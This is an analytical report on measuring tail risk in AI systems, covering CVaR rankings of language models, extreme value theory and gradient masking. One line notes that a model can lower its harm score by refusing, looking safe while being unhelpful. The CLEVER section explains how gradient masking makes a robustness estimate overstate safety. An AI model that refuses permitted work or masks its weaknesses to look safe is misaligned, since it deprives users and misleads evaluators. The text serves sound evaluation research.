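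The three judges' scores are combined by a formula that falls between their average and their maximum. If two judges give 0.1 and the third gives 0.9, the combined score is about 0.69, well above the average of 0.37. A single alarmed judge therefore has a large influence, which helps if that judge has noticed something real and hurts if it has misread the answer. The four dimensions then add up to a cumulative risk score:

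L = −ln(1 − h₁) − ln(1 − h₂) − ln(1 − h₃) − ln(1 − h₄).

An answer that scores 0.2 on every dimension gets L = 0.89. One that scores 0.9 on a single dimension and 0 on the rest gets 2.30, and raising the 0.9 to 0.99 doubles L to 4.61. Abhishek and colleagues say that L should be used only to compare models, not as a calibrated probability of harm.

The logarithm in L stretches the severe end of the scale, so a rise in h from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.3 points, while a rise from 0.01 to 0.1 adds less than 0.1. Nitsure and colleagues also took logarithms of their toxicity scores, but theirs stretch the harmless end and compress the severe end by the same amounts. Changing the scale in this way doesn't affect first-order dominance, which depends only on the order of the cases. It can change means, CVaR and second-order dominance, so the evaluator's choice of scale partly determines the ranking.

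For each model, Abhishek and colleagues calculated the mean of L and its CVaR over the worst 5% of prompts, about 45 prompts.

| Model | Mean L | CVaR, worst 5% | 95% interval for CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 | 1.31–2.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 | 3.30–4.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 | 3.15–3.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.87 | 3.48–4.27 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 3.90 | 3.34–4.67 |
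| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.52 | 4.07–4.94 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.29 | 4.95–5.61 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.73 | 5.11–6.49 |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.99 | 5.28–6.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.93 | 6.65–9.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 | 6.89–10.17 |

The table does not support the abstract's claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. Wherever one model's CVaR is more than twice another's, its mean is at least 2.8 times as high.

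Abhishek and colleagues give gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat as an example of a "decision flip", but gpt-oss-120b ranks seventh and DeepSeek Chat eighth on both the mean and CVaR. Their means are close and their CVaRs differ by 0.45, but the gaps are similar in proportion, at 7% for the mean and 8% for CVaR. The 95% interval for the difference in CVaR runs from −0.23 to 1.25, so the data do not establish which model has the worse tail.

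On these prompts, ranking the models by mean harm and by CVaR gives the same order for all but one of the 55 pairs. In that pair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro but a higher CVaR, and the two models' intervals overlap on both measures. The CVaR ranking also agrees closely with rankings by simpler summaries, such as the average chance of any harm, with rank correlations between 0.955 and 0.982.

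The ranking by CVaR is fairly stable. Abhishek and colleagues could statistically separate 44 of the 55 pairs of models, and using the worst 10% or 2.5% of responses instead of the worst 5% reverses only one pair. Removing the Claude judge or the Gemini judge reverses three pairs, so the choice of judges matters more here than the choice between mean and CVaR. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has the best scores, was also one of the judges. Refusing to answer also lowers a model's harm score, so a model can look safe by being unhelpful.

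### Five ranking rules on one set of numbers

Reversals may be rare in one study and common in another, so an evaluator still needs a rule for when they occur. In a hypothetical example, four systems have known true failure rates, and a minor failure counts as 1 unit of harm, a serious one as 10 and a severe one as 100.

| | C | D | E | F | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor failures per 10,000 answers | 200 | 400 | 400 | 300 | |
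| Serious failures per 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | |
| Severe failures per 10,000 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | |
| Expected loss per answer | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.070 | 0.060 | C |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.20 | C |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 2.98 | 1.99 | 3.70 | 3.97 | D |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 20.8 | 10.9 | 10.0 | 30.7 | E |
| At most 1 severe failure per 10,000, then lowest expected loss | excluded | 0.050 | 0.070 | excluded | D |
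| Largest possible loss | 100 | 100 | 10 | 100 | E |

C has the lowest expected loss, a measure that suits an operator who bears all the losses, but the ranking depends on the weights. If a severe failure were weighted at 250 units instead of 100, D would have the lowest expected loss, and at 400 units E would. Few evaluators could justify choosing one of these weights over the others, especially when the harms are as different as a wasted afternoon and a death.

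CVaR keeps many minor failures from hiding the severe ones, and if one system dominates another, CVaR never ranks it lower. But someone has to choose the level, and in this example C ranks first at 5%, D at 1% and E at 0.1%. There is no mathematical reason to prefer any of these levels. A smaller share focuses on more extreme failures but leaves less data. With 901 prompts, the worst 1% is nine prompts and the worst 0.1% is less than one. Reporting CVaR at several levels would at least show whether the ranking depends on the choice.

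An evaluator using a cap excludes any system that fails severely too often, then picks the one with the best average from the rest. This suits harms that no amount of everyday convenience should offset, and a regulator can state the rule in one sentence. Rabanser and colleagues similarly treat safety in AI agents as a hard constraint, so other kinds of reliability cannot make up for any deterioration in it. Abhishek and colleagues propose capping CVaR instead of a failure rate. In their data, a CVaR cap of 4 would admit five models, the same five that have the lowest means.

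A small difference in rates can decide whether a system is excluded if it falls at the cap, while large differences below the cap have no effect. The result also depends on what counts as severe. If the 10-unit failures counted too, E would have 30 per 10,000 and would be excluded. By the rule of three, a system needs about 30,000 answers without a severe failure to show that it meets this cap. D, which meets it exactly, would get through that many without a severe failure only 5% of the time, so a developer would need a system well below the cap to be reasonably sure of passing.

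Checking for dominance requires no weights for minor and severe failures, no level and no cap. C has first-order dominance over F because it has fewer failures of every kind that F has. D has second-order dominance over F because its extra minor failures do less harm than the severe failures it avoids. Nobody who accepts these figures should choose F. But none of C, D and E dominates another, even in the second-order sense, and those are the comparisons people disagree about. Dominance is therefore most useful as a first step to remove bad options.

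The relaxed version ranks C, D and E, but it can give too little weight to the tail. C almost dominates D in the second-order sense, with a violation ratio of 0.023, although C fails severely twice as often. D's running total is lower within the worst 3% of cases. Beyond that point C's is lower, and over most of the remaining range the gap equals the difference between the two means. The integral weights every part of the range equally, so the difference in means largely determines the result. The first-order ratio gives the opposite ranking, with D almost dominating C at a ratio of 0.020, because it squares the gaps, and one gap of 99 units then outweighs 199 gaps of 1 unit. The second-order version is supposed to be risk-averse, but it can be less sensitive to rare failures than the first-order version. This matters less for data like Mix-Instruct, where every answer has a graded score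 and the models differ throughout the range.

Ranking by the largest possible loss favors E. This makes sense if a single severe failure would be intolerable, or if an attacker will search for the worst input and use it repeatedly. But a test shows only the largest loss observed so far, so the ranking can depend on the length of the test. Over 1,000 answers, D has a 90% chance of no severe failure, which would make its largest loss 1. E has a 95% chance of at least one serious failure, so its largest loss is almost always 10 and it usually looks worse than D. Over 100,000 answers, D will almost certainly produce a loss of 100 and look worse than E.

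### Noise in tail rankings

These calculations assumed that the failure rates were known. When evaluators estimate the rates from data, a ranking by tail failures is usually less reliable than a ranking by average harm because it is based on fewer cases.

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) provides the best evidence that language models with equal error rates can have different tails. Wang put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models, and judges scored each error for severity on a scale up to 4, with the highest scores for confident fabrications. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both answered 58.6% of the questions wrongly, but DeepSeek-V3.2's errors were more often severe. In the fitted tails, the number of errors falls by a factor of about 4.5 with each added point of severity for DeepSeek-V3.2, and by a factor of about 13 for Ministral-14B. Of the 210 pairs of models, 31 had error rates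 within five percentage points of each other and tail slopes whose 95% intervals did not overlap. Wang reports 85 such pairs with human scoring, but 31 is the safer figure because the human raters scored only about 35 answers from each of 15 models.

Even the lower figure depends on the scoring method. Two automated judges scored most of the answers, and the count ranges from 7 to 58 depending on whether Wang uses one judge, the other, the harsher score or the milder one. Before the study, Wang decided that the results would count as robust to the severity scale only if the rank correlation stayed above 0.85 when the nine-level scale was made coarser. The correlation fell to 0.43 with seven levels and 0.16 with five.

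The choice of threshold also matters. Larger models tended to have heavier tails when the threshold was fitted separately to each model, but lighter tails when it was fixed at 1.5. A model's tail slope was also almost unrelated to the share of its errors that were severe (a correlation of 0.13), so two evaluators could both claim to rank models by their tails and produce unrelated lists.

Changing the benchmark can also change how models rank. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) combined the prompts from each of five benchmarks for harmful output with the scoring method from each, making 25 combinations. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places, but the ranks of fine-tuned models (those given further training after release) varied considerably. The benchmarks agreed more on concrete harms such as fraud than on privacy or hate speech.

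*Why Risk Matters for Protein Binder Design* (Cotet and Krawczuk, 2025) tested whether choosing algorithms by their worst runs leads to better results in protein design. It simulated laboratory campaigns in which an algorithm repeatedly picks the next protein variants to test, in search of one that binds strongly to a target. The study compared 72 algorithms on 11 datasets, with 20 runs of each, and ranked them by average result and by CVaR, the average over the worst 10% of runs. The two rankings had an overall correlation of 0.47, so they disagreed on roughly a quarter of all pairs of algorithms. On one dataset, the correlation was only 0.15.

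A first analysis seemed to support paying attention to the tail, but it used the same runs to choose the algorithm and to evaluate it. Cotet and Krawczuk resampled the 20 runs, chose the best algorithm by each measure, and compared what the two choices would have cost. Choosing by CVaR appeared to save up to $16,000 in a campaign with a budget of $57,600 for new variants. However, an algorithm whose worst runs happened to be mild would rank first by CVaR and then be evaluated on those same runs, which would exaggerate the savings.

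They then ranked the algorithms on 16 runs and tested the rankings on the other four, repeating this for every possible split. The benefit was no longer statistically significant, either on average or in the worst case. With 20 runs, the worst 10% is only two runs, so much of the disagreement between the rankings may have been due to chance. But four held-out runs are too few to rule out a real benefit, and Cotet and Krawczuk conclude that settling the question would take many more runs.

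An evaluator of language models can apply the same check with little effort by using half of the prompts to choose a model and the other half to compare the candidates' CVaR. The check will be too lenient if related prompts end up in both halves, so each family of prompts should stay in one half.

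## Extreme value theory applied to a neural network's largest errors

CVaR and stochastic dominance compare the worst cases in a test, but don't estimate how bad cases outside the test could be. If errors are independent and vary continuously, the next error exceeds all N errors in a test with probability 1/(N + 1), as Junike and Oesting point out in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025). After a test of 10,000 cases, a system that makes a million more predictions will exceed its worst tested error about 100 times on average. Extreme value theory estimates the size of those errors by fitting a curve to the largest errors in the test and extending it beyond them.

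In *New Statistical Framework for Extreme Error Probability in High-Stakes Domains*, Michelucci and Venturini (2025) describe a procedure for models that predict a number. They split a dataset at random, train the model on one part, record its errors on the other, and repeat this many times. They then fit a curve either to the largest error from each split or to every error above a threshold. Their main examples use linear regression, but the steps are the same for a neural network.

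### Block maxima

The first version divides the errors into blocks of n and keeps only the largest from each, the block maximum. Suppose the errors are independent and the chance of one above y is e^(−y), an exponential tail. The largest of n errors is at most ln n + z only if all of them are, which has probability

(1 − e^(−z)/n)^n → exp(−e^(−z)) as n grows.

The typical maximum rises with ln n, but the distribution around it approaches a fixed shape. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem extends this to other tails. If the maximum of independent errors, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches any fixed shape with some spread, that shape belongs to one family:

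G(z) = exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}.

Here G(z) is the chance that the maximum is at most z, μ sets the location and σ sets the spread. The tail index ξ describes how quickly large errors become rarer. It is positive for a heavy tail, zero for an exponential one and negative for a tail with an upper limit, which lies at μ − σ/ξ. The theorem gives a limiting distribution for maxima, much as the central limit theorem does for averages.

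### Exceedances over a threshold

Block maxima waste data, because a block with two enormous errors contributes only one. The alternative uses every exceedance, meaning every error above a threshold u. According to the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, whenever block maxima have a limit of the kind above, the amounts by which errors pass a high enough threshold approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution:

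P(error − u > x, given error > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

When ξ is 0, the right-hand side becomes e^(−x/σ). The tail index is the same as for block maxima, but the scale σ is different and depends on the threshold.

Some distributions follow the generalized Pareto formula exactly. If errors follow a power law, with a chance y^(−α) of exceeding y, then an error that exceeds u has a chance (1 + x/u)^(−α) of exceeding u + x, which is the formula with ξ = 1/α and σ = u/α. If errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that chance is 1 − x/(1 − u), so ξ is −1 and the largest possible error is 1. For most other distributions, the formula is an approximation that improves as the threshold rises.

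The usual way to fit the curve is maximum likelihood, which finds the values of σ and ξ that make the observed exceedances most probable. For k exceedances of sizes x₁ to x_k above the threshold, those values maximize

−k ln σ − (1 + 1/ξ) Σ ln(1 + ξxᵢ/σ).

Let ζ be the share of all errors that exceed the threshold. The fitted chance of an error above y is ζ[1 + ξ(y − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ). Setting this equal to p and solving for y gives the tail quantile, the level that errors exceed with probability p:

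y_p = u + (σ/ξ)[(ζ/p)^ξ − 1], or u + σ ln(ζ/p) when ξ = 0.

CVaR takes one more step. Above any higher threshold v, the curve keeps the same ξ, and its scale becomes σ + ξ(v − u). Its mean excess is the scale divided by 1 − ξ, so the mean of the worst share p of errors is

CVaR_p = y_p + [σ + ξ(y_p − u)]/(1 − ξ), for ξ below 1.

### Results on simulated and real data

Michelucci and Venturini first simulated an outcome equal to x² plus random noise between −5 and 5, with x also between −5 and 5. A straight line fits this badly. If x is spread evenly, the best line is flat at about 8.3, so its error cannot exceed 25 + 5 − 8.3, or 21.7. The fit to linear regression's block maxima had a ξ of −0.42 and implied a limit of 21.9, close to the 21.7 calculated directly.

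They also compared seven kinds of model on this task, and the fits show how a ranking can change further into the tail. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, had a typical largest error of 6.9, compared with 7.4 for a support vector model. But its ξ was higher, at −0.07 against −0.29. By these fits, the two models' curves cross at an error size that each exceeds in about one validation set in 300. Gradient boosting is less likely to exceed any size below that point, and the support vector model is less likely to exceed any size above it. The 95% interval for gradient boosting's ξ runs from −0.10 to almost 0, so the crossing point is very uncertain.

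They then applied linear regression to medical records of diabetes progression and to World Health Organization data on life expectancy, holding out a fifth of the records in each split. The last two columns below follow from their fitted parameters.

| | Diabetes progression | Life expectancy (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 442 | 1,853 |
| Mean absolute error | 44.9 | 2.8 |
| Tail index of block maxima | −0.32 | −0.30 |
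| Reported 95% level | 177.2 | 25.6 |
| 95% level from the fitted parameters | 172.8 | 21.3 |
| Upper limit from the fitted parameters | 185.5 | 23.5 |

The reported level for life expectancy is higher than the largest error the fitted parameters allow, so at least one of them is wrong. One of the simulated results is also inconsistent. Michelucci and Venturini report a 95% level of 27.4 for the largest absolute error and 465.7 for the largest squared error in the same blocks. Squaring does not change which error is largest, so the second figure should be close to 27.4², or about 751.

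The paper describes the 95% level as an error that the model stays below in 95% of cases, but for block maxima, a case is a whole validation set. If the largest of about 88 errors in a diabetes validation set stays below a level 95% of the time, and errors are independent, each prediction has only about a 1 in 1,700 chance of exceeding that level. For life expectancy, with about 371 errors per set, the chance is about 1 in 7,200. In the threshold version, the 95% refers only to errors above the threshold.

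The largest of many errors is usually well above the mean, so that gap alone doesn't show that the mean absolute error is an overly optimistic assessment, as the paper also claims. If the diabetes errors followed a bell curve with the same mean absolute error, the typical largest of 88 would be about 142, not far below the fitted 152, so ordinary errors would produce most of the gap. For life expectancy, a bell curve would put the typical largest error at 10.5 years, well below the fitted 18.2, so the tail does contain information that the average misses.

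The intervals around these estimates are much too narrow. For the diabetes data, Michelucci and Venturini give a 95% interval of −0.330 to −0.320 for ξ, but they obtained their maxima by repeatedly splitting the same 442 records. The record with the worst prediction is in a fifth of the validation sets and usually has the largest error there. The second-worst has the largest error in most of another 16%. If retraining leaves the order of the errors roughly unchanged, ten patients account for about nine-tenths of all the maxima, however many splits there are. The threshold fit on the same data gave a ξ of −0.18, although in theory the two estimates should agree.

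### Networks with an upper limit on their errors

Junike and Oesting studied neural networks that replace a slow but exact calculation. If the exact function and the network are both continuous, and the inputs lie in a closed, bounded region, the error is continuous too and must have a maximum. The tail index therefore cannot be positive, although ordinary maximum likelihood sometimes gives a positive estimate. Their method first estimates the upper limit y* from the largest errors, then estimates ξ as

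(1/k) Σ ln[(y* − εᵢ)/(y* − u)],

where the εᵢ are the k errors above the threshold. Every exceedance is closer to the limit than the threshold is, so each logarithm is negative and so is the estimate.

One test of extreme value theory used a network that prices stock options and 100 independent test sets of 100,000 contracts each. From a single test set, the method estimated a 0.26% chance of an error above a threshold of a third of a US cent, compared with 0.25% in all the sets combined. It also estimated almost exactly how far those errors exceeded the threshold on average. Its estimates were accurate for errors as rare as 1 in 10,000 but unreliable for rarer ones. A test set of 100,000 contains about ten 1-in-10,000 errors, so the method worked within the range of the data but failed to extrapolate beyond it.

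Knowing that a limit exists also doesn't show where it is. Financial losses may be limited by the size of the whole company and still look heavy-tailed in any sample. The argument does not apply to outcomes with unlimited random noise, which no network can predict.

### Extrapolating to one in a million

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 independent errors and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile, which leaves 500 exceedances. The fitted scale is 1. For the one-in-a-million error, ζ/p is 0.05/0.000001, or 50,000. This table gives distances above the threshold for three values of ξ:

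| ξ | Error exceeded once in 10,000 | Error exceeded once in a million | Mean of the worst millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 6.2 | 10.8 | 11.8 |
| 0.2 | 12.3 | 38.5 | 49.4 |

The one-in-a-million error is almost nine times as far above the threshold when ξ is 0.2 as when it is −0.2. Even a large sample may not settle which value is closer. When ξ is above −0.5 and the number of exceedances, k, is large, the standard error of the estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k. If the estimate is 0 and k is 500, the standard error is 0.045 and the 95% interval for ξ runs from −0.088 to 0.088. This uncertainty alone gives a range of 7.0 to 18.0 for the one-in-a-million error. The range is 4.8 to 8.3 for the one-in-10,000 error, which is about as rare as the largest error in the test.

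Errors in the estimates of σ and ξ partly cancel, so a full calculation would give somewhat narrower ranges. One method of forecasting rare language-model misbehaviour fixes ξ at 0 in advance, which narrows the ranges much more but makes the answer depend on that assumption being right.

### Choosing the threshold

The analysis so far takes the threshold as given. A low threshold includes ordinary errors that don't follow the limiting curve, which biases the fit, while a high one leaves few exceedances and a noisy estimate. If the evaluator in the example moved the threshold to the 99.5th percentile and kept 50 exceedances, the standard error would rise to 0.14. If the estimate were again 0, the range for the one-in-a-million error would be 5.6 to 36.9 above the original threshold.

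Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, reviewed more than 40 ways to make this choice. Two of the oldest use graphs. The mean-excess plot shows, for each candidate threshold v, the average amount by which errors above v exceed it. Where the generalized Pareto curve holds, this average is

[σ + ξ(v − u)]/(1 − ξ),

a straight line in v with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). The evaluator looks for the point above which the plot is roughly straight. The stability plot shows the estimate of ξ at each candidate threshold, and the evaluator picks the lowest one above which the estimate stays about constant.

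Reading either plot takes judgment. Both are noisiest at the highest thresholds, and neighbouring estimates share most of their data, so a smooth stretch may mean little. Michelucci and Venturini recommend the stability plot but say it is harder to use when the tail has an upper limit, as it did in all their examples.

A fixed percentile avoids this subjectivity. Junike and Oesting consider the top 1% of errors a reasonable choice in many cases. Belzile and Davison object in principle to any fixed share, because the theory requires the share to shrink as the sample grows. They also want at least 20 exceedances whatever the sample size. But when comparing AI systems, choosing the percentile in advance stops an evaluator from trying several thresholds and reporting the one that makes a favoured system look best.

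Automatic rules choose the threshold with a formula. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (Murphy, Tawn and Varty, 2023) describes a rule that resamples the values above each candidate threshold, refits the curve to each resample, and measures the average gap between the fitted and observed quantiles. It then chooses the threshold with the smallest gap. In Belzile and Davison's simulations, no rule was best for every distribution, and many returned the lowest candidate threshold.

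The same review applied the rules to 139 summers of daily rainfall in Padua. Fourteen methods, based mostly on the generalized Pareto curve, kept between 34 and 663 exceedances and gave values of ξ from 0.07 to 0.24. Their estimates of the rainfall expected once in 100 years were much closer together, from 108 to 125 millimetres, but the data already cover more than 100 years. The differences in ξ would matter far more when estimating the rainfall expected once in 10,000 years.

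Another 21 methods, most of which assume a heavy tail, gave 100-year levels from 48 to 348 millimetres. The lowest figure is clearly too low, because about 45 days in the record had more rain than that. An evaluator can catch this kind of mistake by comparing the fit with the observed tail, and can show how much the estimate depends on the threshold by reporting it at several thresholds.

### Dependence, slow convergence and infinite means

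The standard error of ξ assumes independent exceedances. The life-expectancy data contain up to 16 annual records for each country, so a country that the model predicts badly can produce a cluster of exceedances. Paraphrased prompts can also produce clusters in tests of language models. The traditional remedy is to keep only the largest exceedance in each cluster. This leaves fewer data but gives a more accurate count of independent exceedances. Belzile and Davison found that correlation between successive observations made little difference to which threshold the rules picked, but that ignoring it badly biased the estimated extremes.

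Slow convergence is harder to fix, because more data at the same threshold do not help. In theory, errors that follow a bell curve have a ξ of 0. But when Belzile and Davison fitted ten million exceedances above the 95th percentile of a bell curve, they got −0.12, and even above the 99th percentile they got −0.09. The first fit implies that no error can be more than about 5.6 standard deviations above the mean, although a bell curve has no limit. It puts the one-in-a-million error at about 4.5 standard deviations, a level that errors actually exceed three or four times in a million. That may be close enough for many purposes, but not for estimating the chance of an error above six standard deviations, which the fit puts at exactly zero.

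Tails with ξ of 1 or more have no finite mean, and therefore no finite CVaR. This can't be seen from the measured CVaR, because every finite sample has a finite average. CVaR estimates also become very imprecise as ξ approaches 1. With 500 exceedances and an estimated ξ of 0.8, the 95% interval for ξ runs from 0.64 to 0.96, so the factor 1/(1 − ξ) in the CVaR formula could be anywhere between about 3 and 24. A tail quantile is finite for any ξ, so it is the safer measure to report when ξ is near or above 1.

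### A forecast checked against later data

Collecting more data can show whether an extrapolation was right. Baez, Olivas and colleagues (2025) did this for software tests in *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory*. Their tool searches for pairs of secret inputs, such as passwords, that make a program do very different amounts of work. An attacker could use the difference in running time to learn the secret. They wanted to predict the largest difference that a longer search would find.

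Their introductory example is a password check. They fitted an exponential tail to 13 exceedances from the first 3,226 trials and then ran 20,000 more trials. The differences below are measured in program instructions.

| Further trials | Predicted maximum | 95% interval | Largest difference found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 43 | 36–50 | 84 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 39–62 | 84 |
| 5,000 | 59 | 42–76 | 96 |
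| 10,000 | 66 | 45–88 | 96 |
| 20,000 | 73 | 48–99 | 96 |

The largest difference was above the interval at four of the five horizons. Thirteen exceedances are very few, and the early forecasts look low even compared with the data used to make them, since the first 3,226 trials had already produced a difference of 69. The search also uses its earlier trials to find larger differences, so the trials are neither independent nor drawn from one fixed distribution. Testing an AI system with an attacker that improves during the test violates the same assumptions. Baez and colleagues had more success on larger programs, where their estimates never fell below the worst difference found but were 33% to 207% too high.

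### Failures absent from the sample

Even with independent errors, a well-chosen threshold and fast convergence, the fit describes only the kinds of failure that the sample contains. Suppose a system usually makes ordinary errors but, with probability q, suffers a separate fault:

P(error > y) = (1 − q) × P(ordinary error > y) + q × P(fault error > y).

Suppose the ordinary errors are those of the worked example with ξ = 0, and the fault produces an error 1,000 units above the threshold in one case in 100,000, the same rate as system B's severe failures in the report's first example. As in that example, about 90% of tests with 10,000 cases miss the fault. In those tests, the estimate of ξ, its standard error, the stability plot and every test of fit have the same distribution as they would for a system without the fault, so no refinement of the method can distinguish the two systems.

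The evaluator would then estimate the one-in-a-million error at about 10.8 above the threshold. The true figure is 1,000, because the fault occurs ten times in a million cases. The fitted probability of an error that large is 0.05 × e^(−1000), which is effectively zero.

This is consistent with the theorem, which describes what happens as the threshold approaches the largest possible error. In this system, a threshold close enough to that maximum would lie above all the ordinary errors, where the test contains no data. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) point out in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that any statistical guarantee about a region without data requires additional assumptions. The assumption here is that whatever produces moderately large errors also produces the extreme ones.

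Without that assumption, the test supports only the rule-of-three limit on the rate of unseen faults. For 10,000 clean cases, that limit is about 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the one-in-a-million rate in the extrapolation. Conformal prediction, which builds prediction intervals from past errors without assuming a shape for the tail, has the same limitation. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that its intervals become infinitely wide when the required confidence is too high for the amount of data. With 10,000 past errors, this happens at any confidence above 10,000/10,001.

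The assumption that a system's largest errors have the same cause as its moderate ones is fairly plausible for a network that approximates a smooth pricing formula, where large errors tend to be bigger versions of small ones. It is much less plausible for a medical assistant whose moderate errors come from vague wording and whose lethal ones come from confusing milligrams with micrograms. An evaluator who suspects a second cause would learn more by testing for it directly than by fitting a tail to the errors from the first.

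### CLEVER and gradient masking

One attempt to apply extreme value theory to neural networks ran into a version of this problem. Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice that make the network give a wrong answer. A successful attack shows that a change of a certain size can fool the network, but a smaller one might also work. A guarantee needs a lower bound, a size below which no change can fool the network.

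Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed a score called CLEVER in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It estimates a lower bound on the size of the change to an image that would alter the network's answer. Let g be the network's score for the correct class minus its score for a wrong one, so that the answer changes when g falls to zero. If g can fall by at most L per unit of change to the image, no change smaller than g/L can bring it to zero. L is the steepest slope of g within a chosen distance of the image. Searching every point in that region is impossible because an ImageNet image has about 150,000 input values.

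CLEVER therefore measures the slope at 500 batches of 1,024 random points and keeps the steepest slope from each batch. It fits the block-maximum distribution with negative ξ to these 500 values and uses the fitted distribution's upper limit as L. This extrapolates as far as possible, because it estimates the level that slopes never exceed rather than one they exceed once in a million samples.

The distribution fitted the sampled slopes well for almost every image. On most images, the score was below the smallest successful change the attacks found, as a lower bound must be. For two of the three ImageNet networks, the score was too high on at most 4% of images. For the third, Inception-v3, it was too high on 15% to 25% of images under one of the attacks, depending on which wrong answer the attacker aimed for. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small. However, attacks rarely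 find the smallest change that works, so the true share of images with too high a score could be larger.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows that the CLEVER score can be wrong by any amount. If a network first rounds each input value to one of 255 levels, the image barely changes, so the network is about as easy to fool as before. But the rounded values stay constant except where they jump between levels, so the network's slope at a random point is almost certainly zero. CLEVER then treats the network as constant and gives it a high robustness score. This is gradient masking, in which a network's slopes carry no useful information about how to fool it.

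A true staircase function has jumps, but CLEVER is only meant for functions without them, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a short, steep ramp. Narrower ramps are steeper, and random points are less likely to land on them. If the ramps filled a ten-millionth of the region, all 512,000 samples would miss them about 95% of the time. The ramps are like the separate fault in the mixture above, but the problem is harder here because the rarest slopes are also the most dangerous. Goodfellow concluded that an estimate of a bound should not be treated as a bound.

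Weng and colleagues replied later that year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They argued that CLEVER is for designers who know how their network works and can ignore the rounding step when they calculate slopes. They tested this approach on 100 ImageNet images with the DenseNet network. For randomly chosen wrong answers, the average score was 0.36 without rounding and 0.26 with it, so the rounding no longer made the network look more robust.

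The reply deals with masking that the evaluator knows about. Goodfellow had already accepted that removing a known staircase might give reasonable estimates. He was more concerned about masking that nobody has noticed, such as slopes so small that a computer rounds them to zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, but it remained in use. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) included it in a software library for testing networks, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of ways to estimate L, still presents it as the method based on extreme value theory.

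## A test of whether tail shape distinguishes language models

Two systems can have the same average error and CVaR but differ in how bad their rarest failures are. Suppose two language models have the same mean severity, and the worst tenth of each model's answers exceeds the same 90th percentile by 1 unit on average, so their CVaRs are equal. If the models have tail indices of 0 and 0.2, the generalized Pareto formula puts their one-in-a-million answers 11.5 and 36 units above that percentile, respectively. An evaluator who could measure the tail index would therefore find a difference that can't be found from the mean and CVaR.

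*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether tail shape distinguishes language models by the toxicity of their output. Four open-weight models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, each completed the same 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that can lead a model into offensive language. Zhou scored the severity of each completion by the probability that it was toxic, as estimated by the classifier Detoxify. Zhou looked for two models with practically equal means and CVaRs but different tail indices, and found none.

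### Five gates and two pass criteria

Zhou preregistered the test by fixing its rules before the main runs. A pair of models must first pass five checks, or gates, and failing any one ends the comparison. A pair that passes all five must then meet two criteria before its tail indices count as different.

| Step | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Gate: equal means | The 95% interval for the difference lies entirely within ±0.10 |
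| Gate: equal CVaRs, worst 10% | The 95% interval for the difference lies entirely within ±0.20 |
| Gate: sample size | Each model has at least 500 exceedances |
| Gate: goodness of fit | The Anderson–Darling test does not reject the generalized Pareto curve for either model |
| Gate: stability | Moving the threshold two percentile points up or down changes each tail index by less than 0.05 |
| Criterion: separate intervals | The two models' 95% intervals for the tail index do not overlap |
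| Criterion: effect size | The estimated tail indices differ by more than 0.10 |

The gates for means and CVaRs are stricter than the usual test for a difference. A small sample often fails to show that two means differ, but that isn't evidence that they are equal. These gates require the whole interval to lie within a narrow band, so a pair can pass only if the data rule out a larger difference. The tolerances apply to a transformed score, on which a shift of 0.10 corresponds to a rise in the probability of toxicity from about 0.0030 to 0.0033.

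The test needs a goodness-of-fit gate as well as a stability gate because, as Belzile and Davison warn, a stability plot gives no assurance that the curve fits. They recommend checking the fit in the upper tail as well. The effect-size floor of 0.10 is large enough to matter. In the opening example, raising the tail index from 0 to 0.1 would move the one-in-a-million answer from 11.5 to 19.5 units above the 90th percentile.

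### The sample needed to compare two tail indices

With n exceedances per model, the standard error of (1 + ξ)/√n for one tail index becomes (1 + ξ)√(2/n) for the difference between two independent estimates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% significance level, each model therefore needs

n ≥ 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(1 + ξ)²/Δ² ≈ 15.7(1 + ξ)²/Δ².

Zhou calculated the following sizes for tail indices near zero:

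| Difference in tail index | Exceedances per model | Prompts per model, threshold at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |
| 0.07 | 3,204 | 64,080 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |

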